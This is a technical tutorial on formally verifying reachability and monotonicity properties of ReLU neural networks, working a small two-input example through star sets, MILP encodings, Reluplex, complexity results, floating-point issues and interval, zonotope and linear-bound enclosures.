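# Verifying reachability and monotonicity of neural networks

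## What the two properties say and what it means to prove them

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Most of the work concerns robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's decision unchanged. Engineers and lenders often need other properties. An aircraft controller must never issue certain commands in certain situations. This is a question of reachability, or which outputs the network can produce from a given set of inputs. A credit score must not fall because the applicant's income has risen. This is a question of monotonicity, or whether raising one input can ever lower the output.

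### A network and a specification

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the vector z from the previous layer, computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Training fixes W and b, so a verifier (the program that searches for a proof) treats them as constants. The most common activation in verified networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

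Two inputs and two ReLUs are enough to show both properties at work. Let

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(2·x1 − 1), with 0 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1.

The sum x1 + x2 is never negative on this square, so the first ReLU is on throughout and returns x1 + x2. The second is off up to x1 = 0.5 and on beyond that. The record of which ReLUs are on and which are off for an input is the input's activation pattern. Inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the network is linear, because a ReLU in a known state either copies its argument or outputs zero. The example network has two linear regions. On the left half of the square f = x1 + x2, and on the right half f = x1 + x2 − (2·x1 − 1) = x2 + 1 − x1. One formula covers both:

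f(x1, x2) = x2 + min(x1, 1 − x1).

As x1 increases, the output rises until x1 = 0.5 and then falls by the same amount. As x2 increases, the output rises over the whole range.

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 0.5 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| x2 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A specification states what the network ought to do. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines it with an input set X and an output set Y. The network meets the specification if its output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The input set is often a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. At VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, the specification file describes the counterexample instead, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits that description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,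 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Testing, proof and the verifier's answer

Testing the example network only at the four corners of the square would miss that its output can leave the range from 0 to 1 and that it depends on x1. The outputs at the corners are 0, 0, 1 and 1, but f(0.5, 1) = 1.5, and moving from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. A finer grid would reveal both facts here. However, a grid with ten values per input has 100 points for two inputs and 10^784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and it may still miss such behavior between its points.

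A proof covers all the points at once. On the square, min(x1, 1 − x1) is at most 0.5 and x2 is at most 1, so f never exceeds 1.5.

Nobody can write such an argument by hand for a network with hundreds of ReLUs, so we need to know how far to trust the program that produces it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is not enough, because a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses the terms slightly differently, with soundness covering the correctness of both verdicts and completeness meaning that the program is guaranteed to terminate.

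Suppose that a verifier uses a method that takes little compute and establishes correct but loose bounds on the example network's output, placing it between −1 and 2. The verifier can then prove that f never exceeds 2. It cannot prove that f never exceeds 1.6, although that is also true, so it should report "unknown". Liu and colleagues warn that a method of this kind may report a violation where none exists, because its estimate of the outputs exceeds the limit while the real outputs do not.

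Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, so unsoundness is the more serious fault. The competition's scoring reflects this: a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. Verifiers have bugs, so Ladner and colleagues also include benchmarks with known answers. One consists of networks built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas. Another has counterexamples placed where the usual gradient-based search is unlikely to find them.

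A proof may also not hold for the deployed network, because most verifiers reason about real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after each floating-point operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks designed to detect and exploit the order and precision of these operations, which misled every verifier tested. A network trained without intent to deceive is less likely to contain such a mechanism, but a proof over the real numbers does not rule it out. The current version of the field's specification language, defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), at least makes the assumption explicit. Users must mark the numbers in a query as real to permit such reasoning, and thereby accept that the result may not hold for the network as executed.

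Proof is also computationally hard. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether an input can violate even a simple linear specification is NP-complete. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Typical cases are easier. In the paper's experiments on networks with 300 ReLUs, the verifier guessed the state of at most about 70 of them along any one line of search.

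### Reachability, with robustness as a special case

The reachable set of a network from an input set X is

f(X) = {f(x) : x in X},

the set of all outputs that some input in X produces. One can ask for more or less of it. The least demanding question is whether the network can reach an unsafe output, that is, whether f(X) touches a given forbidden set. Next comes the output range, the smallest and largest value that each output takes. The most demanding task is to describe the whole set. An answer to a harder question settles the easier ones, but a verifier that only has to rule out one bad region can often stop early.

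For the example network on the full square, the range is exactly [0, 1.5]. The formula gives both limits, and the network attains them at (0, 0) and (0.5, 1). It also takes every value in between, because a single continuous output cannot skip a value on a box. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) rely on the same fact for networks in general in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. With one output, the range is therefore the reachable set. With two or more, the separate ranges only give a box that contains the reachable set. The set itself is made up of flat-sided pieces, one from each linear region, which together can form a non-convex shape. An exact method has to collect all of these pieces.

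*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) names two uses for the range, checking the robustness of classifiers and the safety of controllers. The best-known example of a controller is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype consisted of 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The advisory "clear of conflict" tells the aircraft to keep its course, which would be dangerous with an intruder directly ahead. So the input set is a box of such encounters, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved two properties of this kind, each on 42 of the networks, in roughly eight and three and a half hours of total computing time, respectively. For another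 property, about encounters with a large vertical separation, they found a counterexample that confirmed a fault already seen in simulation.

These proofs cover one decision at a time. They do not show that an aircraft following the advisories will stay clear of the intruder, because each turn changes the next input.

Robustness is also a reachability question. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. The input set is therefore a small box around x, and the forbidden outputs are those in which some other class scores higher than the label of x. Ruan and colleagues reduce the question to a single number, which is the maximum, over all inputs in the box and all other classes, of the other class's score minus the original class's score. The network is robust in the box if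 that number is not positive.

The example network can serve as a classifier if an output of 1 or more counts as "high" and anything less as "low". At the input (0.5, 0.8) the output is 1.3, so the class is "high". On the box of radius δ around that input, the smallest output is (0.8 − δ) + (0.5 − δ) = 1.3 − 2δ. This is at least 1 as long as δ is at most 0.15, so the network is robust at this input up to that radius. It is not robust at a radius of 0.2, because the box then contains (0.3, 0.6), where the output is 0.9 and the class is "low".

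### Monotonicity

A network f is monotone in input i if raising that input, with the others held fixed, never lowers the output. Written out, for any two inputs x and x' in the domain,

if x_i ≤ x'_i and x_j = x'_j for every other j, then f(x) ≤ f(x').

If the output should decrease as an input increases, as default risk should with income, the same definition applies to −f. The inequality is not strict, so a network whose output does not depend on an input is monotone in that input.

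The example network is monotone in x2 because x2 enters the formula only as an added term, so raising it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. The network is not monotone in x1. The pair (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) is a counterexample, since the output falls from 0.5 to 0. If x1 were income and f a credit score, an applicant whose income rose from the middle of the scale to the top would lose their whole score.

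A network is monotone in all its inputs if raising any number of them together never lowers the output. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that this is equivalent to monotonicity in each input separately. On a box, we can get from x to a larger x' by raising one input at a time. Every step stays inside the box, and if the network is monotone in each input, no step lowers the output. A verifier can therefore check the inputs one by one. The same holds for partial monotonicity, which requires monotonicity only in some chosen inputs. The example network is partially monotone, in x2.

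Most applications need only partial monotonicity. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) imposes it on credit models only for features whose economic direction is clear, so that lower income or heavier debt must not reduce the predicted risk of default. It leaves ambiguous features unconstrained. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) describes lenders' monotonicity requirement as a norm that must hold exactly for every input, so a model that breaks it is inadmissible however well it predicts. Meeting this requirement takes a proof, not just a low rate of violations on a validation set.

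Ordinary training does not ensure monotonicity either. Sivaraman and colleagues trained networks on data with a clearly monotone relationship, such as a car's fuel economy against its weight, and looked for counterexamples to monotonicity at the data points. Up to half of the points in the car data had one, and the highest figure across their four datasets was 98%.

The condition that the other coordinates stay fixed is easy to omit. Boetius and Leue's formal version of the property constrains only coordinate i and lets the others differ freely. Taken literally, this is a much stronger requirement. Two inputs that agree in coordinate i would satisfy the premise in either order, so their outputs would have to be equal, and the output could depend only on coordinate i. The example network would fail this requirement even in x2. From (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.1), x2 rises but the output falls from 0.5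 to 0.1. The output falls because x1 changes, so the definition has to hold x1 fixed.

### One run or two

A single input can refute a reachability property. For example, the input (0.5, 1) refutes the specification that f stays below 1.4. Refuting monotonicity requires comparing two inputs. The outputs f(0.5, 0) = 0.5 and f(1, 0) = 0 are each acceptable alone, but together they show that f decreases as its first input increases. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty, and if two runs are enough to refute it, as here, a 2-safety property. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) makes the same distinction between properties of one execution and properties that relate several.

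The distinction has affected the VNN-LIB format, whose first version allowed a specification to mention only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies into a larger network, and nothing told the verifier that the halves were identical. Roy and colleagues let a specification declare the same network twice, and they give monotonicity as one of the uses. A verifier can then apply results about one copy to the other.

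Although monotonicity compares two runs of a network, deciding it is no harder in the worst case than proving that the outputs stay within given limits. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that deciding monotonicity in one input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, the same class as proving output limits. The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network g(z), with values between 0 and 1, that is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution and positive somewhere if it has one. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(g(z) − t). This output is zero for every t where g(z) is zero, but falls as t rises from 0 where g(z) is positive. The new network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast test for monotonicity would also be a fast test for unsatisfiable formulas. Wurm adds that the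 two properties still have different specifications and that only their difficulty is the same.

Problems that are equally hard in this sense can still have very different running times. Two copies of a network have twice as many ReLUs as one, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Around one data point or over the whole domain

All these properties depend on the input set, and its size affects how much a proof establishes. A local property, such as robustness at x, covers a small region around one known input. A whole-domain property, which many papers call global, covers every input the network accepts. The ACAS Xu properties fall between the two, since each covers a large region of encounters but not all of them. In cersyve, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include, the input set is the entire state space of a control task. Its proposers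 say this distinguishes it from most of the other benchmarks.

Boetius and Leue object that local properties cover the input space only sparsely. A thousand proofs around a thousand data points do not apply to the next applicant unless that applicant falls inside one of the boxes.

Robustness, though, does not extend to the whole domain unchanged. If any two inputs within δ of each other had to receive the same class, the network would have to give every input the same class, because any input can be reached from any other in steps of at most δ. Boetius and Leue therefore use weaker versions, such as a limit on how much the output may change between neighbouring inputs. These versions compare two runs, as monotonicity does. Ordinary robustness needs only one run because its reference point is fixed and has a known class. Monotonicity can apply to the whole domain without being weakened, since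 it makes sense to require that more income never hurt any applicant.

Local versions of monotonicity can hold even where a network is not monotone. A competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace, on networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, uses upward shifts of 5% to 20% from a given data point. If such a check compares each shifted input only with the data point itself, the output at that point is a known number and one run is enough. In the example network, the output at (0.2, 0.5) is 0.7, and raising x1 to any value up to 0.8 gives an output of at least 0.7, so the check succeeds. But the network is not monotone over that range, because the output falls from 1.0 to 0.7 as x1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

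Larger input sets take longer to verify. At one of the inputs that Katz and colleagues examined, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. A whole domain also contains inputs that will never occur. Sivaraman and colleagues note that an arbitrary counterexample to monotonicity may lie far from any real data, so a proof can fail because of an applicant who does not exist. Such a counterexample may be acceptable for some uses, but not for a score that must be monotone for every input, as Tan describes it.

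## Computing the exact reachable set

Two methods can settle a reachability question exactly for a ReLU network. One propagates the whole input set through the network layer by layer and collects every output. The other uses a solver to check whether any input leads to a forbidden output. Both are complete in principle but may take exponential time, because some ReLUs are on for part of the input set and off for the rest.

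### Pushing a set through the layers

Suppose the input set is a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat sides, such as a box. The affine step z → Wz + b maps it to another polytope. Each ReLU then acts on one coordinate. If the coordinate is never negative on the polytope, the ReLU changes nothing. If it is never positive, the ReLU sets it to zero everywhere. If its sign changes, the program cuts the polytope in two where the coordinate is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the coordinate to zero on the other part. The next layer receives both parts and may cut each again.

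In the example network, the inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = 2·x1 − 1. The affine step maps the input square to a parallelogram in the (z1, z2) plane with corners (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Since z1 is never negative, its ReLU leaves it unchanged. But z2 runs from −1 to 1, so the program cuts the parallelogram along z2 = 0. The upper part, with corners (0.5, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), stays as it is. The lower part collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0), which extends beyond the upper part on the left. The union is not convex, so no single polytope describes it.

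### Star sets

The program needs to store these polytopes in a form that keeps every step cheap. A list of inequalities makes cutting easy but the affine step expensive. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), use star sets instead. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α. It contains the points

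x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, for all α with Cα ≤ d.

The affine step replaces the centre c with Wc + b and each basis vector v with Wv, and leaves the constraints unchanged. A ReLU cut adds one constraint to each part, because "coordinate i is at least zero" is a linear condition on α. In the part where the ReLU is off, the program also sets entry i of the centre and of every basis vector to zero. To test the result against an unsafe half-space Hx ≤ g, the program adds the constraint (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, where V is the matrix of basis vectors. A linear program then determines whether any α satisfies all the constraints.

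For the example network, the input square is the star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between 0 and 1. The affine step moves the centre to (0, −1) and changes the basis vectors to (1, 2) and (1, 0). The cut at z2 = 0 then splits the star into two, and the output layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first.

| | ReLU of z2 on | ReLU of z2 off |
|---|---|---|
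| Added constraint | α1 ≥ 0.5 | α1 ≤ 0.5 |
| Centre after the ReLUs | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Basis vectors after the ReLUs | (1, 2) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Output | 1 − α1 + α2 | α1 + α2 |
| Output range | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

The union is the exact reachable set, [0, 1.5]. Adding the condition that the output be at least 1.6 leaves both stars empty, which proves that f stays below 1.6. If the threshold is 1.4 instead, neither star is empty. The coefficients still represent the inputs, so the remaining constraints describe every counterexample. These counterexamples form a triangle with corners (0.4, 1), (0.6, 1) and (0.5, 0.9). Tran and colleagues also computed the complete set of counterexamples for an aircraft network and a property that it violates. Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 intersected the unsafe region, and assembling the counterexamples took about one second.

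Before each cut, the algorithm must check whether the coordinate changes sign, which takes up to two linear programs per ReLU. Bak (2020), in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, reports that these linear programs dominated the running time. Running the network on a single concrete input can reduce their number. If the coordinate is positive for that input, the algorithm needs only one linear program, to find the coordinate's minimum.

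### Asking a solver one question

A user who only wants to rule out one bad output can encode the network and the specification as a single system of constraints and have a solver search for a solution, without computing the whole reachable set. The difficulty is expressing a ReLU with linear constraints.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, describe the usual encoding for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. Let t be the value that enters the ReLU and y the value that leaves it. With an auxiliary variable s and a binary variable u, the constraints are

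t = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺·u, s ≤ M⁻·(1 − u), where u is 0 or 1.

If u = 1, then s must be zero and y = t, so the ReLU is on. If u = 0, then y must be zero and t = −s, so the ReLU is off. The constants M⁺ and M⁻ must be large enough that t always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. They are guaranteed to exist only if the specification bounds every input.

Minimising and maximising an output under these constraints gives its exact range, and *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* uses MILP in this way. A typical solver first lets u take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It branches, trying u = 0 and u = 1 separately, only if the linear program does not settle the question. How often it has to branch depends on M⁺ and M⁻. If both are 1 for z2 in the example network, their smallest valid value, the linear program already returns the true range from 0 to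 1.5. If both are 10, it returns −4.5 as the minimum and the solver has to branch. Tools therefore compute tight limits for every ReLU before they call the solver.

Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, avoids branching in a different way. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps a tentative value for every variable and corrects any that fall outside their bounds. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output value not to match the ReLU of the input value. It corrects these mismatches as it goes, and splits a ReLU into separate on and off cases only after correcting it five times.

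In a simplified run to check whether f can reach 1.4, Reluplex might start at (1, 1), where z1 = 2 and z2 = 1, and set the ReLU output for z2 to 0.6, which makes f 1.4. But ReLU(1) is 1, so the ReLU's input and output are inconsistent. Lowering z2 to 0.6 fixes this but moves x1 to 0.8 and f to 1.2. To bring f back to 1.4, the ReLU's output has to fall to 0.4, which makes it inconsistent with the input again. Further repairs move x1 to 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625, approaching 0.6 without reaching it. Reluplex can end this cycle by splitting the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. In the off case, f is x1 + x2, and (0.5, 0.9) is a solution.

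Splits also tighten the limits on other variables, which can fix more ReLUs without splitting on them. In the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. When two limits contradict each other, Reluplex traces the conflict to the split that caused it and can undo several later splits at once.

The star method builds the entire reachable set before it checks any property, and this step took about 95% of its running time in the experiments by Tran and colleagues. It can then use the same set to check any number of properties that share the input set. A solver such as Reluplex can stop at the first counterexample, but it has to start again for each property.

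### ACAS Xu, then and now

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance prototype described earlier, each have 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. They take up less than 3 MB and were designed to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost determine which of the 45 networks is used.

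Property 1 requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time and timed out on the other four.

Property 3 forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" throughout an input box, which Bak gives in full: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a heading of at least 3.1 radians (almost directly towards the aircraft), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score where four half-spaces intersect, one for each of the other advisories, so the star method adds four constraints to each star and checks whether any part of the star remains.

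Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simpler problems, each of which was to determine whether some output could reach a given value. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in a second each but did not solve the other five within four hours. Its logs recorded a timeout whenever it had to branch. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

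Two years later, Tran and colleagues reported that exact star sets were on average 19 times faster than Reluplex over 17 cases. But they ran the star method on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex did not use parallel computing. For property 3 on one network, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while star sets took 31 seconds on 90 cores and 790 seconds on one. The gain therefore came from the extra cores, which star sets can easily use because each star can be processed separately. An approximate version with one star per layer was much faster even on one core, but could not always determine whether a property held.

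The same ACAS Xu networks are now a routine benchmark. VNN-COMP 2026 tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and six more properties on one network each, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, which its developers had built in two months with an AI coding tool. NNV, which grew out of the star-set program of 2019, solved 177. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, solved 92, so about half of the queries need no case analysis. These networks are also small by current standards. Each has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million.

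### Why the number of pieces can explode

Each ReLU whose input changes sign on a piece splits that piece in two. The number of stars can therefore grow as large as the number of activation patterns, up to 2^300 for an ACAS Xu network. The 421 stars mentioned above are far fewer, partly because the network has only five inputs. The 50 ReLUs of the first layer make at most 50 flat cuts through the five-dimensional input box, which divide it into at most about 2.4 million pieces, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, conceivable activation patterns.

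This protection disappears as the number of inputs grows. If a layer has one ReLU per input, each switching in the middle of that input's range, it cuts a box with n inputs into 2^n pieces. Tran and colleagues ran into this problem on networks that classify images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs. Using exact star sets, they proved robustness for a network of only 140 neurons up to a radius of 0.0058, but the computation ran out of memory at larger radii. On four larger networks, it reached the one-hour time limit.

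Depth can have the same effect even with a single input. Fixing x2 = 0 in the example network and doubling the output gives t(x1) = 2·min(x1, 1 − x1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks and four linear pieces, and every further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies contain 40 ReLUs and produce more than a million pieces. The outputs of each piece cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the reachable set is just that interval, but a program that follows the pieces one by one still has to process them all.

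How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark made with Relusplitter, which rewrites ACAS Xu and other networks so that they compute the same function but more of their ReLUs change sign. The rewriting doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify.

### Reachability is NP-complete

Reachability is NP-complete, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. NP-completeness means that a "yes" answer always has short evidence that is quick to check, and that a fast method for reachability would give a fast method for every other problem with this property. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the 2017 NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues.

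Katz and colleagues proposed using the input itself as evidence, since anyone can run the network on it, but their argument put no limit on how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear program finds a suitable input in polynomial time if there is one. Linear programming theory also limits the number of digits this input needs. Reachability therefore takes only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however large their other parts are.

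The hardness half turns a logical formula into a network. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Give each of the n variables an input x_i between 0 and 1, and let a negated variable count as 1 − x_i. Sälzer and Lange then build a network with a single hidden layer and a single output,

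N(x) = Σ [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)),

where the left sum runs over the variables and the right sum over the clauses, with a, b and c standing for the three entries of a clause. Each bracket is the distance of x_i from ½. The left sum is therefore at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the right sum is zero if every clause has at least one true entry and positive otherwise. So the output can reach n/2 precisely when the formula has a solution, and anyone who could quickly compute the output range of such a network could quickly solve 3-SAT.

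Without the left sum, setting every input to ½ would make a + b + c equal 1.5 in every clause, so every formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues included a component to push the inputs towards 0 and 1, but the version published in 2017 accepted every value in between. They corrected this in a later version.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers (one negative, zero and one positive). The problem is therefore NP-hard for almost any realistic class of networks, although, as the ACAS Xu results show, we can infer little from this about how hard a particular query is.

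### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

These proofs concern real numbers, but both the deployed network and the verifier round their calculations. Rounding in the verifier is easier to handle. Reluplex uses double-precision numbers because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 of its main steps, it measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10^−6. Katz and colleagues say this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Verifiers based on interval arithmetic can do better by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the interval contains the exact result.

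The example network shows how a correct proof can fail in deployment. When x2 = 1 and x1 is the largest double-precision number below 0.5, the real value of f is slightly less than 1.5, but the computer rounds x1 + x2 to 1.5 and outputs 1.5. So a proof that f < 1.5 whenever x1 < 0.5 is correct in real arithmetic but doesn't hold for the program. A property with some margin, such as f < 1.6, still holds here.

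A margin is less reliable when a network adds numbers of very different sizes, because the result depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. The order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds computed for one order may exclude a result that another order produces, and that sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find the worst case. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Bounds hold for the deployed network if its order of additions, precision and rounding are fixed and the verifier follows them step by step. This seems feasible for a small controller on dedicated hardware, but much less so for a large network on a graphics processor.

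Another response is to verify the code. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce. ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks, does not record enough detail to determine the effect of rounding. The few studies that verify the code therefore write the network as a program, usually in C, and verify it as ordinary software.

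VNN-COMP faced the same gap when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so a tool that proved a property and a tool that refuted it could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. The rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but the organisers acknowledge that these verdicts may still depend on numerical details.

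Modelling the rounding exactly is possible in principle, since a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. But Wurm cites a proof that verification in finite arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for specifications written in terms of bits. PSPACE contains NP and is widely believed to be larger, so in the worst case the deployed network is probably harder to verify than its real-number model.

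## Enclosing the reachable set with simpler shapes

A verifier can often compute an enclosure instead of the exact reachable set. An enclosure is a simpler set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce. If it contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe. If it does contain some, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce them.

For the example network, the enclosure [0, 1.5] proves that outputs of 1.6 or more are impossible. The enclosure [−1, 2] is also correct, but it is too wide to prove this. Neither enclosure can prove that the network reaches an unsafe output, because that requires a specific input that produces one. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore starts with a quick search for counterexamples and computes bounds only if it finds none, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

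Most methods start from the input set and enclose the output of each layer in turn, using each enclosure as the input to the next layer. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) notes that the tightness of the result depends heavily on the shape. The shapes differ mainly in how they handle a ReLU. Let l and u be proven lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input z. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is *stable*, so it is linear on the whole set and causes no error. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is *unstable*, and each shape needs a rule for handling it. In the example network, the first ReLU is stable, while the second is unstable because its input, z2 = 2·x1 − 1, ranges from −1 to 1.

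### Intervals

The enclosure that takes the least computation keeps one interval per neuron. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the example network, the first ReLU returns a value in [0, 2] and the second a value in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2], which is wider than the true range of [0, 1.5].

The upper bound of 2 combines the largest value of the first ReLU, which requires x1 = 1, with a zero from the second, which requires x1 ≤ 0.5. No input meets both conditions, but interval bounds ignore the fact that the two neurons share an input. The resulting error multiplies with depth. In the chain of twenty copies of the function t(x1) = 2·min(x1, 1 − x1) from the previous section, each copy doubles the upper bound, so the bound on the final output is 2^20, about a million, although the actual output never exceeds 1.

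### Zonotopes

A zonotope remembers shared inputs. It consists of a centre and a list of generators, which are vectors that can each be multiplied by any coefficient between −1 and 1 and added to the centre. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) writes the unit square in this form as

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1, x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, with e1 and e2 between −1 and 1.

Affine steps are exact. For an unstable ReLU, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the usual rule, which encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l):

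ReLU(z) = λ·z + μ + μ·e, with μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)) and a new coefficient e between −1 and 1.

In the example network z1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and z2 = e1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the rule gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so the second ReLU becomes 0.5·e1 + 0.25 + 0.25·e3. Subtracting it from the first gives

f = 0.75 + 0.5·e2 − 0.25·e3.

The e1 terms cancel, and the result is the exact range, [0, 1.5]. The rule also gives the exact range, [0, 1], for the chain of twenty copies, without following its linear pieces one by one.

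Such luck is unusual. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses an equally small network, x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y between 0 and 1. It computes the larger of its two inputs, so its range is [0, 1]. Intervals give [0, 2]. The zonotope rule gives [0, 1.5], because it allows the ReLU to return 0.5 when x = y = 1, even though the ReLU's input, y − x, is then 0.

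Every unstable ReLU adds a generator, and each affine step has to multiply all of them. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, estimate that this takes roughly as much computation as running the network once per generator. The number of generators grows with the number of neurons.

### Linear bound propagation

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, bound the output between two linear functions of the input. They work backwards. Starting from the output, they replace each layer by its definition until only the network's inputs remain. An unstable ReLU again lies between two lines, but these need not be parallel:

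α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ·(z − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The sign in front of the ReLU decides which line to use. In the example network the second ReLU has a minus sign, so an upper bound on f needs the lower line:

f ≤ x1 + x2 − α·(2·x1 − 1) = (1 − 2α)·x1 + x2 + α.

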